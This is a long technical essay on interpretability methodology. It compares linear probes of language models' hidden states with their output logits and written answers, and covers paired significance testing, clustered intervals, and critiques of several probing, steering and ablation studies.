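| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margins above 0 | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |

Free-text accuracy falls at 8B because the researchers counted the 113 replies without a YES or NO as wrong, not because of the threshold.

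The rise from 84.8% to 94.2% at 8B came entirely from looking only at the probabilities of YES and NO. This forced choice already gave 94.3% with the ordinary cut-off of zero, so the fitted number added nothing, although the paper lists the rise among the successes of fitting one number.

The probe kept a small advantage in the larger models. Qwen3-4B gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies that it was wrong on 30 trials that the model got right. The net gain was therefore 22 trials out of 1,200, or 1.8 points. Reporting only the 52 corrected errors would greatly overstate the probe's advantage.

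### Ninety prompts and some reversed answers

Villuri and colleagues tested whether the threshold also explains why accuracy differs between prompts. They used five models from three families, with three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options. Of the 120 configurations, 90 used labels with a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO. Across those 90, offset size and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93.

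The bell-curve model shows why the relationship is so strong. With a margin AUC of 0.98, accuracy would be:

| Threshold offset | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 51% |

An excellent ranking therefore adds almost nothing to accuracy once the offset reaches two standard deviations. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, since a model that always gives the same answer must score 50% on a balanced test. Accuracy also varied two to eight times as much between prompts as margin AUC did, which is more informative than the correlation. Fitting a cut-off for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2.

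The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin AUC was 0.03. Reversing every answer would give an AUC of 0.97, so this case doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses. The model seems to have separated the two kinds of conclusion well but swapped their letters. Moving the cut-off left accuracy at about 50%, but a correction that could also reverse the sign of the margin would work. Checking for an AUC far below 0.5 is therefore worthwhile before concluding that the output contains no information.

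### A maze with nothing to find

The researchers also wanted a task on which the audit should find nothing. They described an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, then asked the model whether a given final position was right. Each wrong position was the right answer to another problem with the same number of moves, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was right. A probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500.

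Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time:

| Number of moves | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.587 | 0.704 |

For the longer paths, Villuri and colleagues conclude that there was almost nothing to decode. This result is useful because it shows that their method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. But the probe had only 1,600 trials. Wu and Wei found that on a model of similar size, a truth probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score. The task and the kind of probe were different, but a larger maze dataset would make the negative result more convincing.

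The shorter paths look more like a misaligned readout than a wrong threshold. The gap of 0.118 is larger than the 0.076 on the logic test, and the margin is barely above chance. By the same bell-curve formula, the best possible cut-off would give about 56% accuracy, compared with 65% for the probe. The paper treats this as a smaller version of the logic result, but a new cut-off would fix much less of it. (Qwen3-1.7B did fit the threshold account. Its accuracy on the maze task was 52.5%, its margin AUC was 0.799, and a fitted cut-off raised its accuracy to 70.9%.)

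### Logic or plausibility?

The maze was necessary because a reader can sometimes spot an invalid conclusion without reading the premises. "The bridge is safe because it failed inspection" sounds wrong whatever came before it. Villuri and colleagues measured this by taking away the premises or replacing them with those of another problem, then probing Qwen3-0.6B again:

| What the model read | Probe AUC |
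|---|---|
| Premises and conclusion | 0.962 |
| Another problem's premises and the conclusion | 0.828 |
| Conclusion alone | 0.817 |

Much of the probe's success therefore doesn't require any logic. Flipped negations make up 88% of the invalid conclusions in the main test, and negations were especially easy, with an AUC of 0.933 from the conclusion alone. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". For those, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

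The researchers ran this check on the probe but not on the logit margin, so we don't know how much of the margin's AUC of 0.887 comes from the premises. A plausibility judgement may reach the output while some of the logical judgement does not, and the average over all items would hide this. Reporting the margin's AUC separately for the role swaps would help settle the question.

### When the model writes its own conclusion

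Many claims about hidden knowledge come from tests in which a model writes a free-form answer and a probe predicts whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also ran this kind of test, asking models to write the conclusions themselves. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

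They also labelled the answers in two ways. One counted how many keywords an answer shared with the correct conclusion. The other used two leading language models as judges, which agreed with each other at least 99% of the time. When tested on new structures, the AUCs were:

| Labels | Ten visible features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict standard (Qwen3-4B) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
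| Judges, lenient standard (Qwen3-4B) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Adding the hidden states to the visible features didn't improve the predictions. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the mistakes were easy to recognise from the text. The probes did no better at predicting success before the model had written anything. A classifier using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat all of them.

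The keyword labels were also badly wrong. They marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5% under their strict standard, so at least 65% of the answers labeled correct by keyword failed that standard.

Keyword labels can make a probe appear to detect correctness when it doesn't. Suppose a model writes 100 long answers and 100 short ones, and ten of each are correct. Long answers contain more words, so 60 of them pass the keyword test, while only ten short ones do. A probe that detects only length would have an AUC of 0.77 on the keyword labels and 0.50 on the true ones. Testing it on new topics wouldn't reveal the problem, because long answers contain more keywords there too.

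*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports similar problems in research on detecting false answers to questions. Labels based on word overlap made detectors look better than they were, and answer length alone could match some of the complex methods.

However, Villuri and colleagues go too far when they suggest that visible features reproduce published probing results in general. Their models wrote very few correct conclusions, and many of the failures were obvious fragments. Orgad and colleagues tested short factual answers, where a wrong city looks much like the right one. Visible features may explain some of those results too, but testing this would require running the ten-feature classifier on the same answers.

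### Problems with the audit

All the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and both tasks are artificial. The logic test prompts contain everything needed to answer, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can recall a fact. Answers and margins were tracked across the 90 configurations, but the main gaps between probe and margin come from a single prompt.

The probe also reads the answer token in Qwen3-0.6B but the last prompt token in the two larger models. The answer can't have helped the probe at 0.6B, because it was always YES, but the model had run one more step by then. The difference in position probably matters little, since AUC in Qwen3-0.6B levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 at both positions. Using the last prompt token at every size would have removed the doubt.

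The paper reports that a probe trained on Qwen3-0.6B had an AUC of 0.990 when applied to Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family. This result is hard to interpret because Qwen3-0.6B has hidden states of 1,024 numbers and Phi-3.5-mini has 3,072. The same weights can't work on both without a way to convert between them, and the paper doesn't describe one. The researchers may have trained a new probe on Phi-3.5-mini with the same problems. That would show that both models encode validity, but not that they encode it in the same way.

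### Gaps that a new cut-off can't close

The paper's largest claim is that the output logits already contain most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge. This holds for the logic test, but a shared offset can't explain the gap that *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) reports, because its measure depends only on how a score ranks the answers to each question, and a shared offset doesn't change that ranking.

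*Opening LLM Judges* tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the better-looking answer is worse. A judge might always favor the first answer, which would act like a threshold offset. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels that preference, but it lowered the judges' accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%. A probe on the same judges reached 84.6%.

About half of that difference may come from length. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark, and a probe can learn that rule from its labels. On a subset where length didn't predict the right choice, the probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdicts 48.2%. Neither position nor length explains this 20-point gap, so a misaligned readout is the most likely of the three diagnoses, although only the probe learned from labels.

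Sometimes a study lacks the reading that would allow a diagnosis. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted a wrong intermediate answer into multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the error with an AUC above 0.98, while none of the measures of output uncertainty they compared exceeded 0.70. But a model can be certain of its next step without having judged whether the previous one was right. Asking the model "Is there a mistake above?" and reading the logit margin would have given the output the same target as the probe. Without that, the results can't distinguish a wrong threshold from a misaligned readout. (The same probes were near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, which is a different target again.)

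### Locating the gap in the representation

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, place the problem earlier, in the hidden states. They trained two linear probes on the same states. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. Some of the accuracies were:

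| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: answers | Qwen2.5-7B: knowledge probe | Llama-3.1-8B: answers | Llama-3.1-8B: knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 76.3% |
| BBQ-Age (questions that invite age stereotypes) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K (maths, as multiple choice) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% |
| MMLU, science subjects | 65.2% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% |

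The gap is large for truthfulness and bias but almost zero for scientific knowledge. On TruthfulQA, it shrinks with model size, from 22.2 points in Qwen3-4B to 14.2 in Qwen3-14B and 9.6 in Qwen3-32B.

Each probe has one list of weights per option, and together these lists define a small set of directions in the hidden state. Park and colleagues found that the average angle between the two probes' sets of directions was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90 degrees in the late layers, about the same as for random directions. They conclude that the model carries the correct answer and its own choice along separate paths. Benchmarks with larger angles also had larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though the Qwen result could be due to chance.

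This correlation is less impressive than it looks. The gap is how often the knowledge probe's choice differs from the model's, and the prediction probe's choices closely match the model's. So the gap in effect compares the two probes' answers, while the angle compares their weights. We should expect probes that usually agree to have more similar weights, whatever causes their disagreements.

They also tried to close the gap with a method called KAPPA. It makes the smallest change to the hidden state that sets the prediction probe's scores to a multiple of the knowledge probe's scores. Applied at six layers, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5% in Llama and from 58.8% to 64.1% in Qwen. When Qwen answered the questions without answer options, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%.

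These gains show that changing the hidden states can change the answers, but not that misaligned directions caused the original mistakes. KAPPA pushes the model towards the knowledge probe's prediction, so it should help whenever the probe is more accurate than the model, and it can lower accuracy when the probe is less accurate. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B got 63.5% right and its knowledge probe got 56.6%. Applying KAPPA at one layer lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

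A threshold offset could also explain this gap. A preference for a particular letter or position is probably not the cause, because Park and colleagues used the prompt format that gave the most balanced choices out of 32 and asked each question with the options in several orders. But a model can also prefer a kind of answer wherever it appears. About half of the BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice for them is "undetermined". Across all questions, Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, while the knowledge probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Llama must therefore have missed it on at least 23% to 37% of all questions, which accounts for most of its total error rate of 32% to 40%.

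That looks much like a wrong threshold for choosing "undetermined". We could test this by adding a constant to that option's score, fitted on the probe's training questions, and measuring how much of the gap remains. TruthfulQA has no single option whose score could be shifted this way, so its gap is better evidence for a problem in the representation. But its true and false answers may differ in style, and the knowledge probe learned from more than 2,000 labelled examples. Training a text-only classifier and lightly fine-tuning a model on the same examples would show how much of the 20-point gap is left to explain.

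## Analysing paired results and reporting them

In a matched comparison, every item has two results, one from the probe and one from the model's output. Two accuracies alone don't show how often the methods were right on the same items, so the analysis should start from the pairs. In an invented test with 1,000 yes-or-no items, they might be:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
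| Probe right | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Probe wrong | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

The probe's accuracy is 75% and the output's is 67%, a gap of 8 points. The two methods had the same result on 780 of the 1,000 items, so the gap comes entirely from the other 220. Only the probe was correct on 150 of these and only the output on 70, and (150 − 70)/1,000 gives the 8 points.

### Testing the gap

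McNemar's test treats those 220 disagreements as coin tosses. If the two methods were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. With b for the items only the probe got right and c for the items only the output got right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 80²/220 ≈ 29

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so luck is a very poor explanation for a value of 29. A 95% interval for the gap, with n items, is

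(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

which gives 8 ± 2.9 points. If we ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as results on separate sets of questions, the interval would be 8 ± 4.0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired version whenever two models answer the same questions. Both usually find the same questions hard, and pairing removes that shared variation at no cost.

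When there are few disagreements, the choice of McNemar test version matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios. The exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, was far too cautious, although many people choose it for small samples because it sounds safest. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%.

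Reporting b and c lets readers choose which test to run. *PriorProof* (2026), which compares a program with a language model at judging the novelty of mathematical proofs, reports counts of 8 and 15 and an exact p-value of 0.210. From those counts, we calculate a mid-p value of about 0.15, which leads to the same conclusion.

### The 70 items that only the output got right

In the invented test, replacing the model's output with the probe's answer gains 150 right answers and loses 70. Someone who always knew which method to trust would get 820 right. The output therefore contains useful information that the probe misses. If the probe were simply a clearer view of the answer the model was about to give, it would correct some of the output's mistakes and rarely spoil a right answer.

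Some of the 70 disagreements may be noise. Two probes trained on different samples of the labels would also disagree on some items, as would two wordings of the question. Counting those disagreements shows how many to expect when there is no difference in information. Looking at each method's confidence also helps, as Liu and colleagues did in *Cognitive Dissonance*.

In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, the probe on Qwen3-4B was right in 52 trials where the written answer was wrong, and the reverse was true in 30. McNemar's statistic is 5.9, and the probe's accuracy is higher by 1.8 ± 1.5 points. That looks like a small but real advantage, provided that the 1,200 trials are independent.

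### Items that come from templates

The trials probably aren't independent, because they share 30 logical structures. Suppose the 1,000 items in the invented test also came from 50 templates with 20 items each. If a template's wording suits the probe, the probe may do better on many of that template's items at once, so those 20 items provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

To measure this, score each item +1 if only the probe was right, −1 if only the output was right, and 0 otherwise. If these scores have a correlation of 0.1 within templates, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of

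1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The 1,000 items carry about as much information as 345 independent ones, so the interval widens by the square root of 1,000/345, about 1.7, to 8 ± 4.9 points. A correlation above about 0.36 would make the interval include zero. In the logic test, each structure has 40 trials, so a correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval for Qwen3-4B to 1.8 ± 3.3 points, and we could no longer be confident that the probe did better.

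In real evaluations, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but raised it by only a tenth on RACE-H, which has about three. These figures are for one model's score. The effect on the gap between two scores may be smaller, since a hard passage can lower both equally.

We can calculate the error directly, without assuming a correlation. For templates of equal size, let D be the number of probe-only items minus the number of output-only items in a template. Then

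standard error = √(sum of (D − average D)²) / n

Durkalski and colleagues proposed a version of McNemar's test for the same situation. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses it to compare patients' answers with their relatives'. With templates of equal size, the statistic is (ΣD)² / Σ(D²). In the invented test with a correlation of 0.1, we would expect a statistic of about 80²/750, or 8.5, instead of 29.

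Adding items to the same 50 templates would barely narrow the interval, which would be about 4 points either side even with unlimited items. Miller's sample-size formula implies that detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time would take about 1,900 independent items, or 5,400 items grouped 20 to a template.

### AUC, sampling and more than two readings

McNemar's test doesn't work for AUC, because a single item has no AUC. We can instead draw 50 templates at random with replacement, calculate both AUCs on the drawn items, subtract one from the other, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. An item that appears in several prompt wrappers also needs to be resampled with all its wrapped versions.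 *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and clustered results from a table of items.

(Resampling the test items still treats the probe as fixed. Training it again on different labels shows how much the gap depends on the particular training set.)

When outputs are sampled, using only one answer per question adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on 164 programming problems at about 4 points with one answer per problem and 1 to 2 points when several are averaged. An averaged score may be a fraction, so the analysis needs a standard error for the paired differences instead of McNemar's test.

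A study with three readings, such as free text, forced choice and a probe, has three pairwise comparisons. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* audits five language models on the same 100 orthodontic questions. It first uses Cochran's Q to test whether any of the accuracies differ, then compares pairs of models using McNemar tests with Holm's correction. For three comparisons, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, stopping at the first failure.

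### MedProb

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) used paired tests to compare probes with the answers of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three medical benchmarks. PATH-VQA covers pathology and has only yes-or-no questions, while SLAKE and VQA-RAD cover radiology and have mostly yes-or-no questions.

For three models, they read the answer in three ways. The model wrote free text, or they took the option to which it gave the highest probability, or a linear probe predicted the correct option from the last token of the input. The average accuracies over the three benchmarks were:

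| Model | Free text | Option likelihood | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 45.9% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 65.4% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.1% | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| Average | 59.8% | 64.4% | 78.6% |

This design removes several mismatches between the probe and the generated text. Both use the same model and target, and the probe reads the position from which the answer begins. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also chose the layer on a separate validation set. Option likelihoods remove the effect of rambling or unreadable replies, which accounts for 4.6 points of the 18.8-point gap between text and probe.

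The remaining 14.2 points are unevenly spread. The probe's average lead over option likelihood was 27 points on PATH-VQA, 10 on SLAKE and 5 on VQA-RAD. For Qwen3-VL-8B on VQA-RAD, the lead was 1.5 points, or four questions.

The McNemar tests compare the probe only with free text, and eight of the nine results were significant. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B on VQA-RAD, with a gap of 5.1 points, an interval from −0.4 to 11.0 and a p-value of 0.098. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not test the probe against option likelihood, the harder comparison, where a lead of four questions would be no evidence of a difference. (The VQA-RAD accuracies in these tests fit 272 questions, although the paper gives the number as 263 after removing nine with missing images.)

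The paper also leaves out the four counts, but we can recover them for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on PATH-VQA. The accuracies on 500 questions were 86.2% and 59.8%, so the probe got 132 more right. Only one split of the disagreements also gives the reported p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻²¹:

| | Text right | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 262 | 169 |
| Probe wrong | 37 | 32 |

The probe was correct on 88% of the questions where the model's text answer was correct and 84% of those where it was wrong, so the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the text's. The probe therefore doesn't seem to be just a more accurate reading of the answer given in the text. But the text answers were only about 10 percentage points above chance, so many of the correct ones may have been lucky guesses, and any accurate classifier would show a similar pattern.

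### What the training labels explain in MedProb

The largest remaining mismatch is in the labels. The probe was trained on up to 1,000 labelled questions from each benchmark, while the main results for the models' answers used none. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat fine-tuning as the fair comparison. They fine-tuned two models on each benchmark's full training set, then trained a probe on up to 1,000 of the same questions.

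On PATH-VQA, the fine-tuned models' answers scored as well as the probe, so the largest gap in the study disappeared. The probe still led by 5.2 points on SLAKE and 10.8 on VQA-RAD. The VQA-RAD result is hard to trust because fine-tuning seems to have damaged the models. Their average score there fell from about 70% to 59.5%. SLAKE provides the best evidence of a surviving gap, since fine-tuning improved the answers there.

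Three worked examples in the prompt also failed to help most models. Average accuracy fell in six of nine, although it rose by 5.8 points in the largest, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The paper did not fit a cut-off to the option likelihoods, which would have been the simplest use of the labels. A badly placed cut-off could explain why LLaVA-7B's option likelihoods were right on only 45.8% of PATH-VQA's questions. The paper calls option likelihood an upper bound on what prompting can extract without decoding, but a fitted cut-off or a better prompt could exceed it.

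Moving the probe to another benchmark shows how much it relies on the right labels. These are the accuracies on PATH-VQA:

| Model | Written answers | Probe trained on PATH-VQA | Probe trained on SLAKE | Probe trained on VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 62.8% | 82.2% | 63.0% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | 56.0% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.8% | 83.8% | 58.6% | 58.6% |

Without labels from PATH-VQA, the probe's lead of 19 to 29 points shrinks to between −1 and 6. This poor transfer means that the hidden states contain no obvious "correct answer" signal that works for both pathology and radiology images. It doesn't prove that the probe learned quirks of the benchmark, because the two kinds of image look very different.

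Nourbakhsh and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones and retrained the probes. On VQA-RAD, these probes scored 68.4% for both models tested, about the same as the models' written answers with the real images (68.1% and 69.6%). A probe can therefore match the written answers by learning which answers tend to go with which questions. Real images raised probe scores by 7 to 16 points across SLAKE and VQA-RAD, so the probes trained with them do use image information. The paper gives no blank-image result for PATH-VQA, where it would be most useful.

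Another set of results probably reflects reply format. On OmniMedVQA, which has four options per question, Qwen3-VL-30B's written answers were right 6% of the time, while its probe was right 88% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and the 2-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 65%. A fault in extracting the larger model's answers seems more likely than Nourbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that generation suppresses its knowledge. The likelihoods the model assigns to each option would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them for this benchmark.

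MedProb is good evidence that a classifier trained on these models' hidden states with a small labelled dataset can outperform an untuned prompt. It is much weaker evidence for its broader conclusion that the bottleneck is getting the knowledge out of the model.

### Reading the outcomes

The following table assumes a matched comparison with enough items to distinguish the scores:

| Outcome | What it supports | What to check next |
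|---|---|---|
| Probe ahead of the text, but level with the logit margin | The answer reaches the output probabilities, and the cut-off or reply format loses it | A fitted cut-off and forced choice |
| Probe ahead of the logit margin too | A trained classifier can extract something that the margin misses | Fine-tuning on the same labels, and a text-only baseline |
| Output ahead of the probe | The probe misses information that reaches the output | More labels, other layers and tokens, a nonlinear probe |
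| Both at chance | Neither method found the answer | More labels and a better prompt, before calling it absent |

The first two outcomes correspond to the wrong threshold and the misaligned readout that Villuri and colleagues describe. The second outcome needs the most care, because a text-only baseline can remove the probe's lead. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read the first 48 tokens of two attempts at the same problem and picked the correct attempt in 71% of 237 pairs. A word-count classifier given the same tokens was correct in 76%. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by 2.4 points over the best prompt features, which is less than the variation between test folds.

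A model's output can outperform a probe simply because the model is small. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares probes with sentence probabilities at choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair. The probe ranged from 13.4 points behind to 6.9 points ahead, and tended to do relatively better in larger models. Someone who tested only small models would conclude that probing is the worse method.

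### What to report

A reader can check a comparison if the paper includes entries like these, which come from an invented study:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, exact revision code, bf16, same run for both sides |
| Prompts | Ten wrappers with the chat template applied, saved as token numbers in a public file |
| Token position | Last prompt token, which produces YES or NO |
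| Layer rule | Inner cross-validation in each round, with results for every layer in an appendix |
| Target | Truth of the statement, from reference answers |
| Labels | 500 for the probe, and the same 500 for choosing the prompt, fitting the cut-off and fine-tuning |
| Exclusions | None. Free text has 14 unreadable replies, counted as wrong |
| Baselines | Fitted logit margin, fine-tuned model, word counts, shuffled labels |
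| Results | All four paired counts, the number of templates and a clustered interval |

Several recent papers handle parts of this list well. *Before the Choice* (2026) names the exact revision of Gemma 4 31B, the number format and the token it reads. It also recalculates the model's logits from the saved hidden states and checks that they give the same A-or-B choice, which would catch many recording mistakes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives each random step its own seed, so rerunning the code in a different order produces the same data splits.

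The rule for choosing settings can matter as much as the settings themselves. In the altered-sentence test by Rubin and colleagues, the probe beat the finished base model's answers by about 10 points when settings were chosen to suit each method, but by 45 points when the vector was added at layer 6 for both. They disclose that they picked the common setting after looking at the results, so the 45-point gap is not the result of a planned test.

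### Reviewing an abstract

Here is an invented abstract with the kind of mismatch this list should expose:

> We trained linear probes on an 8-billion-parameter open model to classify 2,000 statements about medicines as true or false. The best of 32 layers reached 84% accuracy on held-out statements. The developer reports that its 70-billion-parameter model answers 71% of questions about medicines correctly. Probing is therefore 13 points more accurate than asking. Language models know more about medicines than they say. Hospitals could use our probe to check medical advice.

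Suppose the full paper shows that the researchers chose the layer by its held-out accuracy and never asked the 8B model anything.

| Sentence | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trained probes on the 8B model | Yes | It describes what the researchers did |
| 2. Reached 84% | Not as a fair estimate | They chose the layer on the test statements |
| 3. The 70B model scores 71% | Yes, as a quotation | It applies to another model and other questions |
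| 4. Probing is 13 points better | No | Model, prompt, task and labels all changed along with the method |
| 5. Models know more than they say | No | The 8B model never had a chance to answer |
| 6. Hospitals could use the probe | No | Short statements aren't medical advice, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate |

The researchers could fix most of this without more computing power. They could ask the 8B model whether each of the 2,000 statements is true, read the logit margin and the hidden state from the same token, and choose the layer and the cut-off on training statements. If the probe then scored 81% and the fitted margin 78%, they could accurately write as their fourth sentence, "On the same statements, the probe was 3 points more accurate than the model's own output with a fitted cut-off." They could use the paired counts to test whether the 3-point difference is more than noise.

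## Extending the design to steering, ablation and activation descriptions

Researchers also study hidden states with methods other than probes. A fair comparison still requires the same model, prompt and target, but each method tends to break these requirements in its own way:

| Method | What it does | Usual mismatch | Matched version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a direction to the hidden states as the model runs | Prompt: the direction comes from one kind of text and the test uses another | Find and test the direction on the same kind of text |
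| Ablation | Removes a direction from the hidden states | Target: the probe predicts one thing and the test measures another | Measure the output that the probe was compared with |
| Logit lens | Applies the vocabulary matrix to an intermediate layer, as if it were the last | Help: the matrix suits the last layer, while a probe fits each layer separately | Use a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer |
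| Sparse autoencoder | Breaks a hidden state down into a few active features out of thousands | Target: a feature's label, often written by a language model, may not fit what it detects | Score the feature on the probe's labelled items |
| Activation description | A second model takes in the hidden states and answers questions about them in words | Model: the second model may answer from its own knowledge | Ask the second model the same question without the hidden states |

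### Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe shows that information is decodable, while steering and ablation can test whether the model uses it. For a direction w of length 1, they replace the hidden state h with

steering: h + a·w

ablation: h − (w·h)w

where a is the strength of the push. After ablation, a probe that reads along w gives every item the same score.

Steering and ablation can disagree. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the first entry of its hidden state, which tracks harm, is above 2. The second entry tracks formality, and the harmful requests in the training data happen to be formal. A researcher finds the direction (0.1, 0.995), which is almost entirely formality. Adding 25 times this direction to a harmless request at (0, 0) raises the harm entry to 2.5, so the model refuses. Removing the direction from a harmful request at (3, 4) only lowers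 the harm entry to 2.57, so the model still refuses. Steering along the direction causes refusal even though the model doesn't use formality to decide whether to refuse.

Successful steering shows that adding a direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour, not that the model was already using that direction. Ablation is a better test of reliance, but it is also inconclusive. Behaviour may stay the same because later layers rebuilt what the researcher removed. It may also change because the edit damaged the model in general, so the test needs a random edit of the same size for comparison.

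The result also depends on which output is measured. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic problem, so removing the validity direction could destroy its ability to rank conclusions without changing any written answer. That loss would show up in the AUC of the logit margin.

### Scoring several methods by one intervention

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to compare such methods on a single target. They used the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and probes to steer models towards a topic, such as Paris, and checked whether the topic appeared in the generated text. They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts.

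The two lenses did best on simple topics. But the interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model worked better. The test may also have favoured the lenses, because their features are vocabulary tokens and success meant producing related words.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, produced similar results. The 2024 rankings are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old, but researchers still need a common scale for the strength of an intervention. Bhalla and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the hidden state. This measure isn't quite fair because a move of the same size can disrupt the model badly in one direction and hardly at all in another. Later work has instead compared edits at the same level of side effects.

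### The best probe is not the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, took this approach with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested a series of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other, Σ describes how hidden states vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. With a large λ, w is simply the mean difference Δμ. With a smaller λ, w also adjusts for the variation within classes.

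This adjustment can help a probe without helping steering. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is on average 1 higher for true statements than for false ones, and the second entry has the same average for both. Within each class, each entry has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A probe along the mean difference, (1, 0), has an AUC of 0.76. The best linear probe, (1, −0.9), uses the second entry to cancel noise in the first and has an AUC of 0.95. Steering along this probe's direction would also change the second entry, even though its average is the same for true and false statements.

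Sadeghi and Becker measured probing by AUC and steering by the change in the model's preference for true answers or positive words. They compared directions at steering strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount on 200 neutral sentences.

The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two seemed to do better still. But the probe had read up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained 24 words and "Overall, the experience was". Using the steering prompt for both removed most of the gain:

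| Model | Gain over the mean difference, different texts | Gain, same texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 31% | 3% |
| Qwen | 56% | 31% |
| Gemma | 27% | −1% |

The main result did survive matching. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. If a probe's direction steers weakly, then, we can't conclude that the model ignores the concept, because the mean difference might steer well. (These probes come from a formula, so ordinary trained probes could behave somewhat differently.)

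Directions don't transfer perfectly between models either. When Sadeghi and Becker converted them with a linear map, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC, and the mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect.

### Random directions and an output-only baseline

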